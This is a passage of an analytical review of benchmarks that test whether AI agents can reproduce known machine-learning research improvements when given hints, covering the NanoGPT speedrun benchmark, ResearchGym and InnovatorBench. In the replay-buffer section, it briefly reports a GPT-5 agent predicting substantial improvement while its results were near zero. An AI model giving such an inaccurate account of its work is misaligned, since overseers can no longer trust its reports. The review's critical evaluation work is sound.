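| Tree | 1 | 3 | no |
| Forest | 3 | 3 | no |
| AIDE | 3 | 1 | yes |
| Multi-AIDE | 3 | 3 | yes |

The flat procedure writes 20 modifications of the starting script and keeps the fastest. The tree and forest procedures repeatedly write three new versions of the fastest script so far, so they never build on a draft that crashes. The AIDE procedures can repair crashed drafts. At each step, they pick a random crashed script to repair with a probability of one half, and otherwise improve the fastest script. A limit of five on repeated repairs keeps them from spending the whole budget on one broken script.

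The search procedure affects what the scores measure. In a flat search, the implementation part of the score reflects whether the agent can write a correct version without debugging in at least one of 20 attempts. With AIDE, it also reflects the agent's ability to read an error report and fix the fault. The procedure also changes the chance that an agent without a hint finds the human idea. If each new draft has a 5 percent chance of including the idea, the chance that at least one draft includes it is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰) with 20 independent drafts and 14 percent with three, although later improvements may still add it. In the formula for the no-hint score, q therefore depends on the search procedure as well as the model.

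Each script could run for at most 60 minutes, so a full search took at most 20 hours and about ten on average. The limit was tightest on the first task, where the starting script needed 45 minutes and a version more than a third slower would fail. On the last tasks, a script could take 20 times as long as the starting one and still finish.

Zhao and colleagues ran every combination of 19 tasks, six hint conditions, five procedures, four models and three seeds, for a total of 6,840 runs. The hint conditions were no hint, each of the three formats alone, pseudocode with text, and all three together. The paper gives the total compute as 6,840 × 8 processor-hours, which allows only one hour per run on eight processors. If each run took ten hours, the total would be about 547,000 processor-hours.

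The four models were R1, o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from early 2025. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes much newer agents that have since beaten the human baseline on an optimizer track of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of time.

### Did the agent make the same change?

An agent can get a good FSR without using the hint, by speeding up the script another way. It can also make the right change and gain nothing because of a small fault elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the agents' scripts with the human ones in two ways.

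For the first comparison, they used a model that turns a piece of code into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that similar code should get similar numbers. They then measured distances between scripts:

distance recovered = 1 − (distance from agent's script to human script) / (distance from starting script to human script)

A perfect copy of the human script scores 1 and an unchanged starting script scores 0. If the starting script is 0.5 away from the human one and the agent's script ends up 0.4 away, the agent has recovered 0.2 of the distance and scores 0.2. An agent that makes large but unrelated edits can end up farther from the human script than it started and score below 0.

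This measure works poorly on tasks with small changes. The 18th record only lowered the cap on the model's logits from 30 to 15, so the distance between the two human scripts is tiny. An agent that makes this change and also rewrites some unrelated lines could get a strongly negative score, even though it has reproduced the record.

Zhao and colleagues found that scripts more similar to the human one tended to have a higher FSR, more so with richer hints, but the relationship is weak. They report R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. Without hints, R² is between 0.00 and 0.03 for the four models. With the mini-paper, it is between 0.08 and 0.17. With all three hints, one model reaches 0.27, the highest value in any condition, but two others are at 0.01 and 0.00. Even in the highest case, this measure of similarity leaves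 nearly three quarters of the variation in FSR unexplained, so it would be unwise to infer from a high FSR alone that an agent made the human change.

The second comparison uses R1 as a judge. R1 receives the starting script, the human changes and the agent's changes. It lists the human changes that affect training speed, checks each of the agent's changes, and estimates what fraction of the human ones the agent implemented correctly. This estimate is closer to what a researcher wants to know, because the judge can ignore unrelated edits and recognize when a record depends entirely on changing 30 to 15. But R1 only reads the code, so it may give credit for a change with a fault that shows up when the script runs, and Zhao and colleagues report no comparison between its scores and human judgments.

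For o3-mini with combined hints, the judge's scores rise with the FSR. In their conference slides, Zhao and colleagues present both comparisons as evidence that agents reproduce the human changes and not unrelated solutions. The correlation is weaker evidence than they imply, because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. An agent is likely to copy most of the changes and gain speed on an easy task, and to do neither on a hard one, so the two scores would correlate across tasks even if the copied changes did not make a given script faster. A stronger test would be to take an agent's successful script, undo only the changes that match the human ones, and time it again.

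## What the NanoGPT speedrun benchmark found at each hint level

Zhao and colleagues tested four models from early 2025. Without hints, the models recovered at most a fifth of the human speedup on average. With pseudocode, o3-mini recovered 40 to 43 percent. No other model passed 34 percent with a single hint. The best score in the experiment was 46 percent, which o3-mini reached with all three hints.

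| Model | No hint | Pseudocode | Text | Mini-paper | Pseudocode and text | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 0.12–0.16 | 0.40–0.43 | 0.16–0.26 | 0.12–0.25 | 0.27–0.38 | 0.24–0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.12–0.20 | 0.07–0.20 | 0.06–0.10 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.20–0.28 | 0.24–0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.05–0.15 | 0.13–0.23 | 0.09–0.19 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.12–0.24 | 0.14–0.26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | at most 0.20 | 0.05–0.18 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.06–0.34 | 0.09–0.30 | 0.10–0.31 |

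Each range runs from the worst to the best of the five search procedures. For the hinted conditions, the standard deviation over three runs was at most 0.05. Zhao and colleagues plot the no-hint averages but don't give the numbers, so the no-hint figures here are averages of the 18 tasks in their per-task charts, which omit the last task and all of Claude's results.

Only o3-mini showed the steep rise, and only with pseudocode. Text and the mini-paper helped it much less. R1 mostly did worse with a single hint than with none, and needed the combined hints to improve. Gemini gained about 0.1 from a hint, and the format made little difference. Claude's scores with the mini-paper ranged from 0.06 to 0.34 depending on the search procedure, so it is unclear which format suited it.

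o3-mini scored about 0.14 without hints, and its published score with pseudocode is 0.41, which is a gain of 0.27 but still 0.59 short of 1. However, the published pseudocode scores are higher than the per-task charts imply. If both scores are calculated from the 18 charted tasks, pseudocode raises o3-mini's score from 0.14 to 0.29, a gain of 0.15 that leaves it 0.71 short of 1.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents struggled to reimplement known improvements even with detailed hints. Both calculations support this for the models tested, but neither shows that implementation was a bigger problem than ideas. The published numbers are close to those in the invented example (0.12 and 0.40), where more than half of the total gap closed only if developers fixed both ideas and implementation.

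### Where pseudocode helped

The effect of pseudocode varied widely across the tasks in the overall average. The next table groups o3-mini's charted scores, averaged over the five search procedures, by the human record the model was meant to match.

| Target record | No hint | Pseudocode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 3 (rotary embeddings, Muon) | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 5, 6, 8, 10 and 11 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
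| 4 and 9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 12 to 20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

On records 5, 6, 8, 10 and 11, o3-mini recovered almost none of the speedup without hints and most of it with the pseudocode. Grouping these tasks by their results somewhat exaggerates the difference, but it is unlikely to be due to chance because the hinted score was higher on all five tasks with every search procedure.

In Record 10, for example, contestants switched the numbers that pass between the model's layers to bfloat16, a 16-bit format that processors handle faster than the usual 32-bit one. Without a hint, o3-mini recovered 1 percent of the speedup. With pseudocode it recovered 81 percent, and with both pseudocode and text it averaged 118 percent, which means it saved more time than the contestants had.

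Developers had used bfloat16 for years, so o3-mini's training data almost certainly covered it. The model apparently either did not try the format in this script or did not find the right place for it. This is a failure to choose what to try, but it is much less serious than being unable to invent a method. A general instruction to check the script for standard speedup techniques might have worked as well as the hint, but Zhao and colleagues did not test one.

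On the first two tasks, though, o3-mini did better without hints than with pseudocode. Without hints, it matched the human time saving for record 2 and recovered about 65 percent of the saving for record 3. With pseudocode, it recovered 63 and 44 percent, respectively. Zhao and colleagues do not describe the scripts behind these scores, so it's unclear whether o3-mini came up with rotary embeddings unaided or saved the time another way.

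For record 3, where contestants introduced Muon, it looks more likely that the successful runs gained their speedup without a working version of Muon. Gemini's averages on this task are nearly all close to 0.21, 0.43 or 0.64, which are the averages three runs would produce if each recovered either 64 percent of the speedup or nothing. The successful runs seem to have recovered about the same amount whether or not Gemini had a description of Muon, and no average for o3-mini, R1 or Gemini exceeds 0.70 at any hint level. If a hint had led to a working version of Muon, some of these averages should have been closer to 1.

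On these two tasks, therefore, the agent did better with its own approach than with the human idea. The difference in prompts may also have contributed, since only the agents without hints were told to plan first.

Records 4 and 9 look like implementation failures, though a fault in the task might explain the record 4 results better than a lack of skill. Contestants had set that record with small improvements to Muon, which cut the time from 24.9 to 22.3 minutes. Both o3-mini and Gemini averaged exactly zero on this task at all six hint levels and with all five search procedures, a total of 180 runs. Timing noise alone should have produced a few small positive scores. One possible fault is a check that every edited script failed.

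Pseudocode alone also led to no progress on record 9, but with all three hints o3-mini made progress under some of the search procedures. The pseudocode for that record may have left out something important.

### Why later records were harder

Scores were lower on later records, both with and without hints. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the later changes, which is plausible for most of them. Record 20, for instance, combined five changes to attention and the optimizers.

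In record 18, contestants only lowered the cap on the model's scores, yet o3-mini recovered between 13 and 20 percent of the speedup when given pseudocode. Complexity cannot explain this, because the change requires editing one number. The pseudocode may have omitted the value. The agent may also have lowered the cap but kept the old number of training steps. The model would then learn more from each batch and reach a better loss, but training would take just as long.

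The human savings were also small by then. The 18th record saved ten seconds, so a score of 0.17 means saving less than two seconds, which is hard to distinguish from luck. With the multi-AIDE search and no hint, R1 recovered between 30 and 46 percent of the speedup on records 16 to 19, more than o3-mini recovered on any of them with pseudocode. R1's savings, about three to five seconds per task, could be real gains from small adjustments, or partly the result of keeping the fastest of 20 noisy measurements.

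Results on records 12 to 20 as a group were low, and hints made little difference. The reason could be hard ideas, incomplete hints, missing knowledge or measurement error, and these results don't rule out any of them.

### Longer hints

On the 18 charted tasks, o3-mini averaged 0.14 both with and without the mini-paper, the longest format and the single hint that should have helped most. The text hint raised the average to 0.20 and the pseudocode hint raised it to 0.29.

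The text hint for record 2 wrongly calls the increase in the learning rate threefold, which allows a partial test of whether errors caused this. o3-mini scored 0.23 with that text, down from 1.00 without a hint. But Gemini scored 0.73 with the same text and 0.72 without a hint, and o3-mini did almost as badly with the mini-paper, which lists the new rate without calling it a threefold increase. The mistake may have hurt some runs, but it can't be the main reason for the drop.

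Adding a longer text hint to the pseudocode also seemed to hurt o3-mini, whose published scores fell by 0.05 to 0.13. Zhao and colleagues suggest that o3-mini may be less able to use a long prompt, while R1, whose scores rose with combined hints, benefits from one.

The charts do not support the first half of this explanation. On the 18 charted tasks, pseudocode with text averages 0.34 and pseudocode alone averages 0.29. The combination does at least as well as pseudocode alone with four of the five search procedures and almost equally well with the fifth. The published averages rank pseudocode alone higher because they give it much higher scores than the charts imply.

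The missing last task could account for this only if o3-mini scored between about 2.4 and 3.0 on it with pseudocode and at most about 0.5 with both pseudocode and text. On that task, an agent told only to reduce the batch size might reduce it more than the human did and save more time, but it would be odd for a second description to remove most of that advantage every time. The evidence that extra text confused o3-mini is weak, whether the cause is the last task or a difference in calculation.

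The same doubt applies to R1's best published score, 0.41 with all three hints and the multi-AIDE search. Its scores on the charted tasks average 0.23.

### Why a hint could make R1 worse

R1 scored lower with the text hint (0.06 to 0.10) than without a hint under all five search procedures. Pseudocode also lowered its score under four of them.

Zhao and colleagues attribute R1's poor scores with hints to faulty code it wrote when attempting the complex changes the hints described. Without a hint, R1 often left the script almost unchanged, which scores about zero, but a badly implemented change can slow training and score below zero.

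None of the charted averages is negative, however, so most of R1's visible loss must be speedups that it found without a hint but not with one. With the tree search, it recovered 102 percent of the speedup for record 2 and 65 percent for record 3 when it had no hint, and nothing on either task when it had the text hint. If R1 spent all 20 steps of a search on broken versions of the change in the hint, it never got to the simpler edits that had worked before.

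Combined hints helped R1, though the highest published scores may overstate how much. On the charted tasks, its average rises from 0.16 without a hint to 0.26 with all three. R1 may do better with longer prompts, as Zhao and colleagues propose, but the combinations also contain more information, so an agent can use one hint to fill a gap in another. To separate length from content, researchers could pad the pseudocode with irrelevant text and see whether R1 still improves.

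### Means and typical runs

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had respectable average scores but ranked near the bottom by interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Zhao and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini were both close to zero by this measure, behind R1.

The mean and the interquartile mean differ when a few runs provide most of the gains. Suppose one agent scores 0 in six runs and 0.8 in two, while another scores 0.2 in all eight. Both have a mean of 0.2. The interquartile mean drops each agent's two lowest and two highest scores. This leaves the first agent with four zeros, so its interquartile mean is 0, while the second agent's is 0.2.

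Zhao and colleagues attribute Claude's result to crashes. Claude sometimes wrote much faster scripts, but far more often its scripts failed to run. This fits Claude but cannot be the general explanation, because Gemini had an equally low interquartile mean and tended to crash less than the other models. Gemini's gains came from only a few tasks. With pseudocode and the AIDE search, for example, it scored zero on 12 of the 18 charted tasks.

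The interquartile mean discards occasional large gains, which matter to a lab that can run many attempts and keep the best one. It is more useful for someone who wants to know what a single run will usually achieve, and it is much less sensitive to an extreme score on the last task. When results are pooled over the models, the interquartile mean still ranks all three hints together first and pseudocode first among the single hints, so pseudocode's advantage over the other formats does not depend entirely on outliers.

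With the mini-paper, Claude averaged 0.06 using the flat search and 0.34 using AIDE. Because these are averages over 19 tasks, a gain of about 5.3 on a single task could account for the whole difference. Steady gains on many tasks could also account for it, and the charts that would show which happened don't include Claude.

### Crashes and copied changes

Zhao and colleagues sorted the steps of each search into those that crashed, those that ran but didn't improve the script, and those that made it faster than the version they started from. The flat search had the highest share of crashes, so most first attempts at a change were faulty. Searches that built on earlier scripts crashed less, and most of their working steps improved the script, except when Claude was the model. As Claude's searches went on, crashed scripts came to outnumber working ones.

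Procedures that repair crashed scripts did not do clearly better than those that don't, which suggests that fixable crashes were not the main obstacle. With single hints, the flat search generally matched or beat the others, and the tree and forest searches, which never repair a crashed script, did about as well as the AIDE procedures. R1 produced more crashes when it had repair steps, which suggests that it was poor at fixing its own mistakes. Multi-AIDE had the highest interquartile mean, but it also explores more alternatives than AIDE, so its lead may not come from repairs.

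Gemini's code was the least likely to crash, so ranking the models by crash rate would have made it the best implementer, yet its FSR remained low. Zhao and colleagues infer that it wrote safe code without correctly implementing the faster methods in the hints.

Agents also sometimes gained speed without copying the human change, which is consistent with the weak link between code similarity and FSR. The R1 judge's scores include a specific case. Zhao and colleagues single out "Record 10" as a task that agents seldom reproduced under any procedure. Under their numbering, this could be either the switch to bfloat16 or the next task, which added shortcut connections between layers and doubled the learning rate. In the conditions the judge examined, o3-mini recovered about half of the human speedup or more on both. Whichever task is meant, o3-mini must have found some of that speed without making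 most of the changes the judge was looking for, so its FSR there is a poor guide to how well it implemented the hint.

### Documentation for an unfamiliar tool

The twelfth record depended on FlexAttention, which PyTorch's developers released in August 2024, possibly after the training data for R1 and o3-mini ended. If the models failed on this task because FlexAttention was missing from their training data, documentation should have helped. At every hint level, Zhao and colleagues gave the agents material from a blog post introducing FlexAttention, including usage examples, in their prompts.

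With the documentation, o3-mini's average score fell from 0.10 to 0.06 and R1's from 0.09 to 0.07, with standard deviations of about 0.01. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had trouble using knowledge absent from their training data.

Humans saved 130 seconds on this task, so o3-mini's decline is a loss of about five seconds. More importantly, both models failed almost completely with and without the documentation. A description of a tool also doesn't necessarily explain how to fit it into a particular script. The experiment shows that this documentation was not enough, but not whether the models lacked understanding of the tool or the ability to redesign the script around it.

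Contestants set the next record, record 13, by gradually widening the stretch of text that attention covers during training. The starting script for this task already contained working FlexAttention code, and pseudocode raised o3-mini's average from 0.13 to 0.31. The model could apparently modify existing FlexAttention code, even though it could not introduce the tool from a description. A working example may have helped o3-mini more than documentation, but the tasks differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

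### Building on the agent's own work

In the main experiment, the agent received a new human-written script for each task. A research agent working alone would have to build on its own results, including its mistakes. Zhao and colleagues tested this with o3-mini, the multi-AIDE search and all three hints. The agent first tried to reproduce record 2, then had to reach record 3 from the script it had just written, and record 4 from the script it wrote for record 3.

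o3-mini recovered about 60 percent of the speedup for record 2, about 20 percent for record 3 and nothing for record 4. Zhao and colleagues contrast the 20 percent with the roughly 60 percent it recovered for record 3 when it started from the human script. The decline across the records looks like strong evidence that errors accumulate.

Much of the drop from 60 to 20 percent disappears when the conditions are matched more closely. The 60 percent figure comes from runs with the text hint, whereas the cumulative experiment used all three hints. With all three hints and the same search, the charts show o3-mini at 33 percent for record 3 when it started from the human script. The remaining drop, from 33 to 20 percent, is small for an average of three runs, since a single run can recover most of the speedup or none. For record 4, o3-mini scored zero in every charted condition, including when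 it started from the human script, so it would probably have failed at the third step even with a perfect script from the second.

Zhao and colleagues say only that they used FSR, so it is also unclear how much of the speedup from an imperfect start counts. After the first step, the agent's script took about 37 minutes by the contest's times, while the human script at the start of the next task took 31.4 minutes. If FSR still measures savings from the human starting time, the agent has to save more than five minutes before it scores above zero, but if FSR uses the agent's own starting time, any saving counts.

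Accumulating errors are still a reasonable worry, but this experiment is too small to measure them, and it ended on a task the agent could not do anyway. A better experiment would use a sequence of records that o3-mini could reproduce individually, such as records 10 and 11.

### Newer models

These results are all for models from early 2025. Zhao and colleagues presented the same four models' results at the NeurIPS conference later that year, and no one has published how current models' performance on this benchmark varies with hint level. Newer agents have been tested on the NanoGPT speedrun, but on other versions of the task and without graded hints.

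Some of those agents have improved the record in the live contest, where there is no human solution for a hint to describe. *Aster* (2026) reports that an agent for scientific discovery, also called Aster, cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by refining the low-level code that runs on the processors. It was the third AI system to contribute a record, after Hiverge and Locus, and all three made improvements of less than 2 percent. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that by April 2026 the contest credited four recent records to AI agents.

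Prime Intellect's experiments of May 2026 came closer to varying what agents know. Agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the optimizer track, which scores entries by how few training steps they need. When the agents could read the contestants' public submissions, the Opus agent got down to 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. When every idea had to pass a novelty check, neither agent beat the baseline.

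This apparently large gain may not come only from access to other people's ideas, because a novelty check is stricter than a no-hint condition. The check also bars an agent from combining methods it already knows, while an agent in the speedrun benchmark's no-hint condition can use bfloat16 or any other familiar technique.

A later experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, removed the novelty rule and internet access. Its 18 models started from a script that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. The agents knew that a better method existed but not what it was. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 81.7 percent of the gap, and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1 percent. These percentages are calculated like FSR, with steps in place of time, but they can't be compared with the 2025 scores because they come from each model's best run on a single task, and Fable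 5's run lasted 8.7 days. After the first 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed about 41 percent of the gap.

The models differed mostly in how they ran experiments. Prime Intellect found that nearly all of them came up with similar ideas and that none invented a fundamentally new method. The stronger models repeated borderline tests with several seeds and returned to rejected ideas after changing other parts of the script. The weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad seed or a crash they had caused. Grok 4.5 twice discarded row normalization, a useful technique, because of errors in its own code.

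OpenAI has also tested newer models on the speedrun. Its GPT-5.6 evaluation used the contest's main track and ran on a single processor for less than a day, according to Prime Intellect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

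## What happens when agents are told the withheld idea

The speedrun's hints combine an idea with settings, formulas and sometimes code, so it is hard to tell which of these helped an agent. ResearchGym's hint briefly describes the core of a published method, which is closer to giving the idea alone.

Garikaparthi and colleagues built the benchmark from papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. They began with 1,387 papers and kept five, each from a different area of machine learning. They removed the new method from each paper's code but kept the data, the grading program and the older methods that the paper had tried to beat. As a check, they put each method back and got close to its published scores.

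| Task | Goal | Withheld idea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continual learning | Learn a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones | Split each update to the model into a direction and a size, and freeze the old directions |
| Materials tokenization | Split scientific text into tokens without breaking up chemical terms | Train a detector for chemical terms and favor those terms when building the vocabulary |
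| Cross-modal retrieval | Match pictures and captions that differ from the training data | Adapt the model using the matches that most resemble its training data |
| Time-series explanation | Show which measurements led a model to its prediction | Compare the series with copies in which random stretches are blank |
| Replay buffer | Learn to control simulated bodies from limited experience | Generate extra experience of the most useful kind |

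The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, had 12 hours, one graphics processor and $10 worth of model use per attempt. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran it three times on each task without the hint and apparently only once with it, since they describe one hinted run per task and give no spread. Normalized performance is the agent's score divided by the withheld method's score, so an agent that matches the method gets 1.

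| Task | No hint, mean of three | No hint, best of three | With hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continual learning | 0.403 | 0.943 | 0.885 |
| Materials tokenization | 0.165 | 0.494 | 0.829 |
| Cross-modal retrieval | 0.626 | 0.963 | 0.928 |
| Time-series explanation | 0.635 | 1.072 | no valid result |
| Replay buffer | 0.141 | 0.343 | 0.021 |
| Average | 0.394 | 0.763 | 0.533 |

Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution is the stronger bottleneck, which by their own rule means that the hint made little difference. But the hinted average is 0.14 above the unaided mean and 0.23 below the unaided best, so whether the hint appears to help depends on the comparison. The mean is the fairer one, because the unaided best is picked from three runs and the hinted agent had only one. Even then, if hinted runs vary as much as the unaided runs did, chance alone could easily produce a difference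 of about 0.2 in the average, which is more than the 0.14 gain.

### What a score of 0.5 means

Unlike FSR, normalized performance gives credit for matching earlier work. The strongest older methods average about 0.95 on it, because most of the withheld methods beat them by only a few percent. An agent that reran those older methods would have scored well above both the hinted and the unaided average, although the instructions asked for something new.

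The averages depend mostly on how many runs broke down or skipped part of the task, so an average of 0.533 doesn't mean that the agent got halfway to the human improvement. None of the five hinted runs improved on the strongest older method, the baseline from which FSR would be measured, and only one of the 15 unaided runs did.

### The five tasks

Materials tokenization shows this best because it had the largest gain. The agent's system has to label the scientific terms in two collections of text, and the main score covers both. Without the hint, no run produced results for both collections. The runs that finished one had accuracy scores (F1, out of 100) of 83.3 and 80.8 on the first collection and 82.3 on the second. With the hint, the agent finished both but scored only 67.5 and 75.7. The main score rose because the agent completed the task, even though its results on each collection got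 worse.

The hinted agent didn't really use the withheld idea either. It added chemical terms directly to an existing tokenizer instead of training a detector and changing how the tokenizer builds its vocabulary. The hint may have helped by suggesting a direction that was easy to simplify, but one run isn't enough to tell.

The apparent gain on cross-modal retrieval, from a mean of 0.626 to 0.928, disappears on closer inspection. This task also has two main parts, one with everyday photographs and one with pictures of people that the system must match to written descriptions. The hinted agent never ran the second part, and its published score equals its average on the photographs alone, relative to the strongest older method. On the same photographs, the three unaided runs were about 3 percent better than the older method on average. (The hinted scores on at least two other tasks also seem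 to be relative to the older method instead of the withheld one, which makes little difference to the averages.)

On continual learning, the agent implemented the withheld idea faithfully and scored 0.885, more than twice the unaided mean but below the best unaided run. It completed only five of ten tasks before it ran out of money. These were probably the first five of the ten groups of images that the model has to learn in turn. If so, the score is inflated, because the model had less to forget.

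The three unaided runs on continual learning support the researchers' conclusion better than the hinted run does. All three used much the same combination of known techniques. Two never worked properly. The third was doing just as badly until its sixth hour, when the agent fixed a numerical fault and the score jumped from about 0.1 to 0.9. Similar ideas therefore led to very different scores, depending on the code. Yet in their detailed account of this task, the researchers call ideation the primary bottleneck, because none of the runs discovered the withheld idea.

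An agent beat the withheld method only on the time-series task, in an unaided run that scored 1.072. The agent explained the gap between the model's first and second choices, rather than the first choice alone as the usual method does, and then smoothed the result over time. The other two unaided runs did much worse.

With the hint, the agent built something close to the withheld method and produced complete results for the main dataset. But it didn't save them in the folders the grading program expected, so the program rejected them. If they had counted, they would have scored about 0.77 and raised the hinted average from 0.53 to 0.69. This counts as a failure of execution, but a research group would have fixed it in minutes, and it affects the average more than most of the agent's scientific decisions do. The hint may also have steered the agent toward a worse idea than the best one it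 could find alone.

The researchers' strongest case is the replay-buffer task, where the agent's generator of artificial experience never produced any. The agent kept checking on a stalled training job for at least ten minutes, and it predicted substantial improvement while the results were near zero. The task text linked to the code of SynthER, an earlier method that also generates artificial experience, so the agent didn't need to build a generator from scratch. Still, two of the three unaided runs scored about 0.05, so most of the apparent harm from the hint comes from comparing the hinted result with the one unaided run that did better.

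### Is execution the stronger bottleneck?

GPT-5 clearly executed badly in this scaffold. On all five tasks, it failed to turn the withheld idea into a result that was better, when compared part by part, than its best unaided work. This does not establish that execution is the *stronger* bottleneck, because the experiment supplies the idea first, which can make execution look like the larger problem.

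Running time also complicates the comparison. The limits were nominally equal, but on four of the five tasks the hinted agent spent its $10 in about three to five hours. Several of the best unaided results came later, after six hours on continual learning, nearly nine on the second collection of materials text and more than nine on the time-series task. A complicated idea may use up money faster because the agent has more code to write and debug. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best unaided runs another 12 hours and $10, without much benefit, but those runs already had working programs, and the hinted runs that stopped halfway were more likely to benefit from an extension.

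The agent's tools may have differed too. In the hinted replay-buffer run, the agent used a tool that starts jobs in the background and checks on them later. Garikaparthi and colleagues tested this tool in separate runs without the hint, and the average fell to 0.132. On the replay-buffer task, for example, the agent mistook empty logs for failure and canceled three training jobs after 52 minutes. If the ordinary unaided runs lacked the tool, the hinted runs had a handicap unrelated to the idea.

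A cleaner experiment would give the agent the same tools in both conditions, run it at least three times with the hint, and score only the parts of a task that both sets of runs completed. Another useful test would give the agent a working implementation of the method with a few faults added. If the agent could repair the faults, its trouble would be building a method from a description, and more debugging practice would help little.

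### Why the unaided ideas were so alike

Garikaparthi and colleagues found the same narrowness on every other task as on continual learning. In cross-modal retrieval, every method the agent proposed pushed the model toward more confident matches. In materials tokenization, all three methods protected chemical terms with patterns or fixed rules. Four of five methods for explaining time series were variants of Integrated Gradients, a standard technique that adds up how a prediction changes as the input moves from a blank version to the real one. Four of five replay-buffer methods prioritized experience at "critical decision boundaries".

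The instructions left the approach less open than the researchers suggest. The continual learning instructions advise the agent to use techniques based on or inspired by LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model. Such techniques were half of the template that every run followed. The phrase "critical decision boundaries" comes from the replay-buffer task's goal statement. The goal statements copy each paper's description of the problem and why it matters, and a good description of a problem often includes much of the solution.

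The agent was still partly at fault. It rarely searched the literature, and when its method scored 20 or 30 percent while an older method scored 80 or 90, it usually kept its method and adjusted the settings. In materials tokenization, the human researchers had gathered thousands of documents to train their detector, and the agent never tried anything that laborious. It is hard to say whether it failed to think of such approaches or reasonably avoided them because of a 12-hour limit.

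These leaks also affect the hint comparison. If the instructions already give the agent part of the idea, the hint adds less, so a small gain is weaker evidence that the agent's problem is execution. Researchers could measure how much the wording matters by rewriting the goals in neutral terms and counting how many different approaches the agent then tries.

### A hint that lowered the average

The hint in *InnovatorBench* includes the full reference solution, which is more than ResearchGym's hint includes, yet it lowered the average score. The benchmark has 20 tasks on developing language models, drawn from 14 papers. It runs on a software platform also called ResearchGym, which is separate from Garikaparthi and colleagues' benchmark. A baseline, often the untrained starting model, scores about 0, and the reference solution scores about 80. Most tasks allow the agent one or two days and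 at least eight large graphics processors.

According to *InnovatorBench*, an experienced researcher who follows the hint can get about 80 percent of the score. The paper reports no trial with researchers to support this figure, which may only reflect the scoring scale, where the reference solution gets about 80 points.

The comparison used one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | No hint | With hint |
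| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data construction | 4 | 25.47 | 15.21 |
| Data filtering | 3 | 30.89 | 16.87 |
| Data augmentation | 5 | 22.73 | 1.00 |
| Loss design | 3 | 12.98 | 22.65 |
| Reward design | 2 | 11.56 | 15.06 |
| Scaffold construction | 3 | 36.63 | 21.04 |
| Weighted average | 20 | 24.01 | 13.88 |

In loss design, the agent changes the quantity that training minimizes. In reward design, it writes the rule that scores a model's behavior during reinforcement learning. *InnovatorBench* attributes the gains on these tasks to their exploratory nature, since the hint spares the agent the search for a method. It attributes the drops on the data tasks to coding mistakes made in copying the solution.

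This explanation is hard to reconcile with another finding in the same paper, that data tasks tolerate small errors and algorithm tasks don't. If coding errors were the problem, the hint should have done the most harm in loss and reward design. Differences in task size might explain the conflict. In one loss-design task, the agent is allowed to edit only one part of one file, and a ready-made script does the training, so a hint about a formula is easy to use. A hint about building a large dataset may require the agent to write a series of programs, any of which can fail. *InnovatorBench* does not explain the fall in scaffold construction, which involves no training.

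### One run per task

The pattern may not be real, though. *InnovatorBench* gives one score per task in each condition, with no repeats or spreads, so it appears to compare single runs. The scores are also close to all-or-nothing. On a task about interpreting scientific journal covers, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0 without a hint and GLM-4.5 scored 85.

Two tasks account for about two thirds of the total fall. One is to produce training data about people's changing mental states, and Claude's score on it dropped from 86 to 5. The other is to pick the 800 best math problems out of 10,000, and the score dropped from 81 to 29. Without these two tasks, the average falls only from 17.4 to 13.5. Of all 20 tasks, Claude did better with the hint on six, did worse on nine, and scored zero both times on five. The average fall across all 20 is 10.1 points with a standard error of 5.3, which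 is suggestive but not conclusive.

The gains are no more reliable. Most of the improvement in loss design comes from one task, keeping a model from becoming too predictable during reinforcement learning, where the agent's score rose from 4.5 to 29.4. In reward design, the score stayed at zero on one of the two tasks and rose by seven points on the other.

Scores may fall with the hint because an agent that believes it has the right answer stops checking and improving its work. The run times suggest this explanation, which *InnovatorBench* does not consider. On the task about mental states, Claude worked for five and a half hours without the hint and only 40 minutes with it. On a medical translation task, where its score fell from 39 to 9, the time fell from more than four hours to 40 minutes. Overall, it worked longer with the hint on five of the six tasks where its score rose, and for less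 time on six of the nine where its score fell. The shorter times could also be a result of failure, if a broken program ended a run early. Checking the logs would settle which explanation is right, and setting a minimum working time would be a simple test of the first.

### Charging for hints

*InnovatorBench* also lets agents choose whether to get a hint. The hint isn't in the agent's files, so the agent has to call a tool to see it, which reduces its final score.

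The developers turned this option off in their main evaluation. In the hint comparison, they had the agent open the hint right after reading the task, so the agent didn't choose whether to use it. They don't state whether the hinted scores include the penalty, but the scores probably exclude it. On the task about mental states, the hinted score is exactly 5.00, the same as two other models got without a hint, and a deduction should have lowered it.

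A score penalty for taking the hint would make the benchmark also test how well an agent judges its own prospects. In the invented example, the hint was worth 0.28 to an agent that finds a good idea in 20 percent of runs, and 0.07 to one that finds it in 80 percent. If the penalty is 0.1, the first agent should take the hint and the second shouldn't. To choose well, an agent needs a fair estimate of both its ideas and its coding. Claude Sonnet 4 would have lost points on average by taking the hint even without a penalty.

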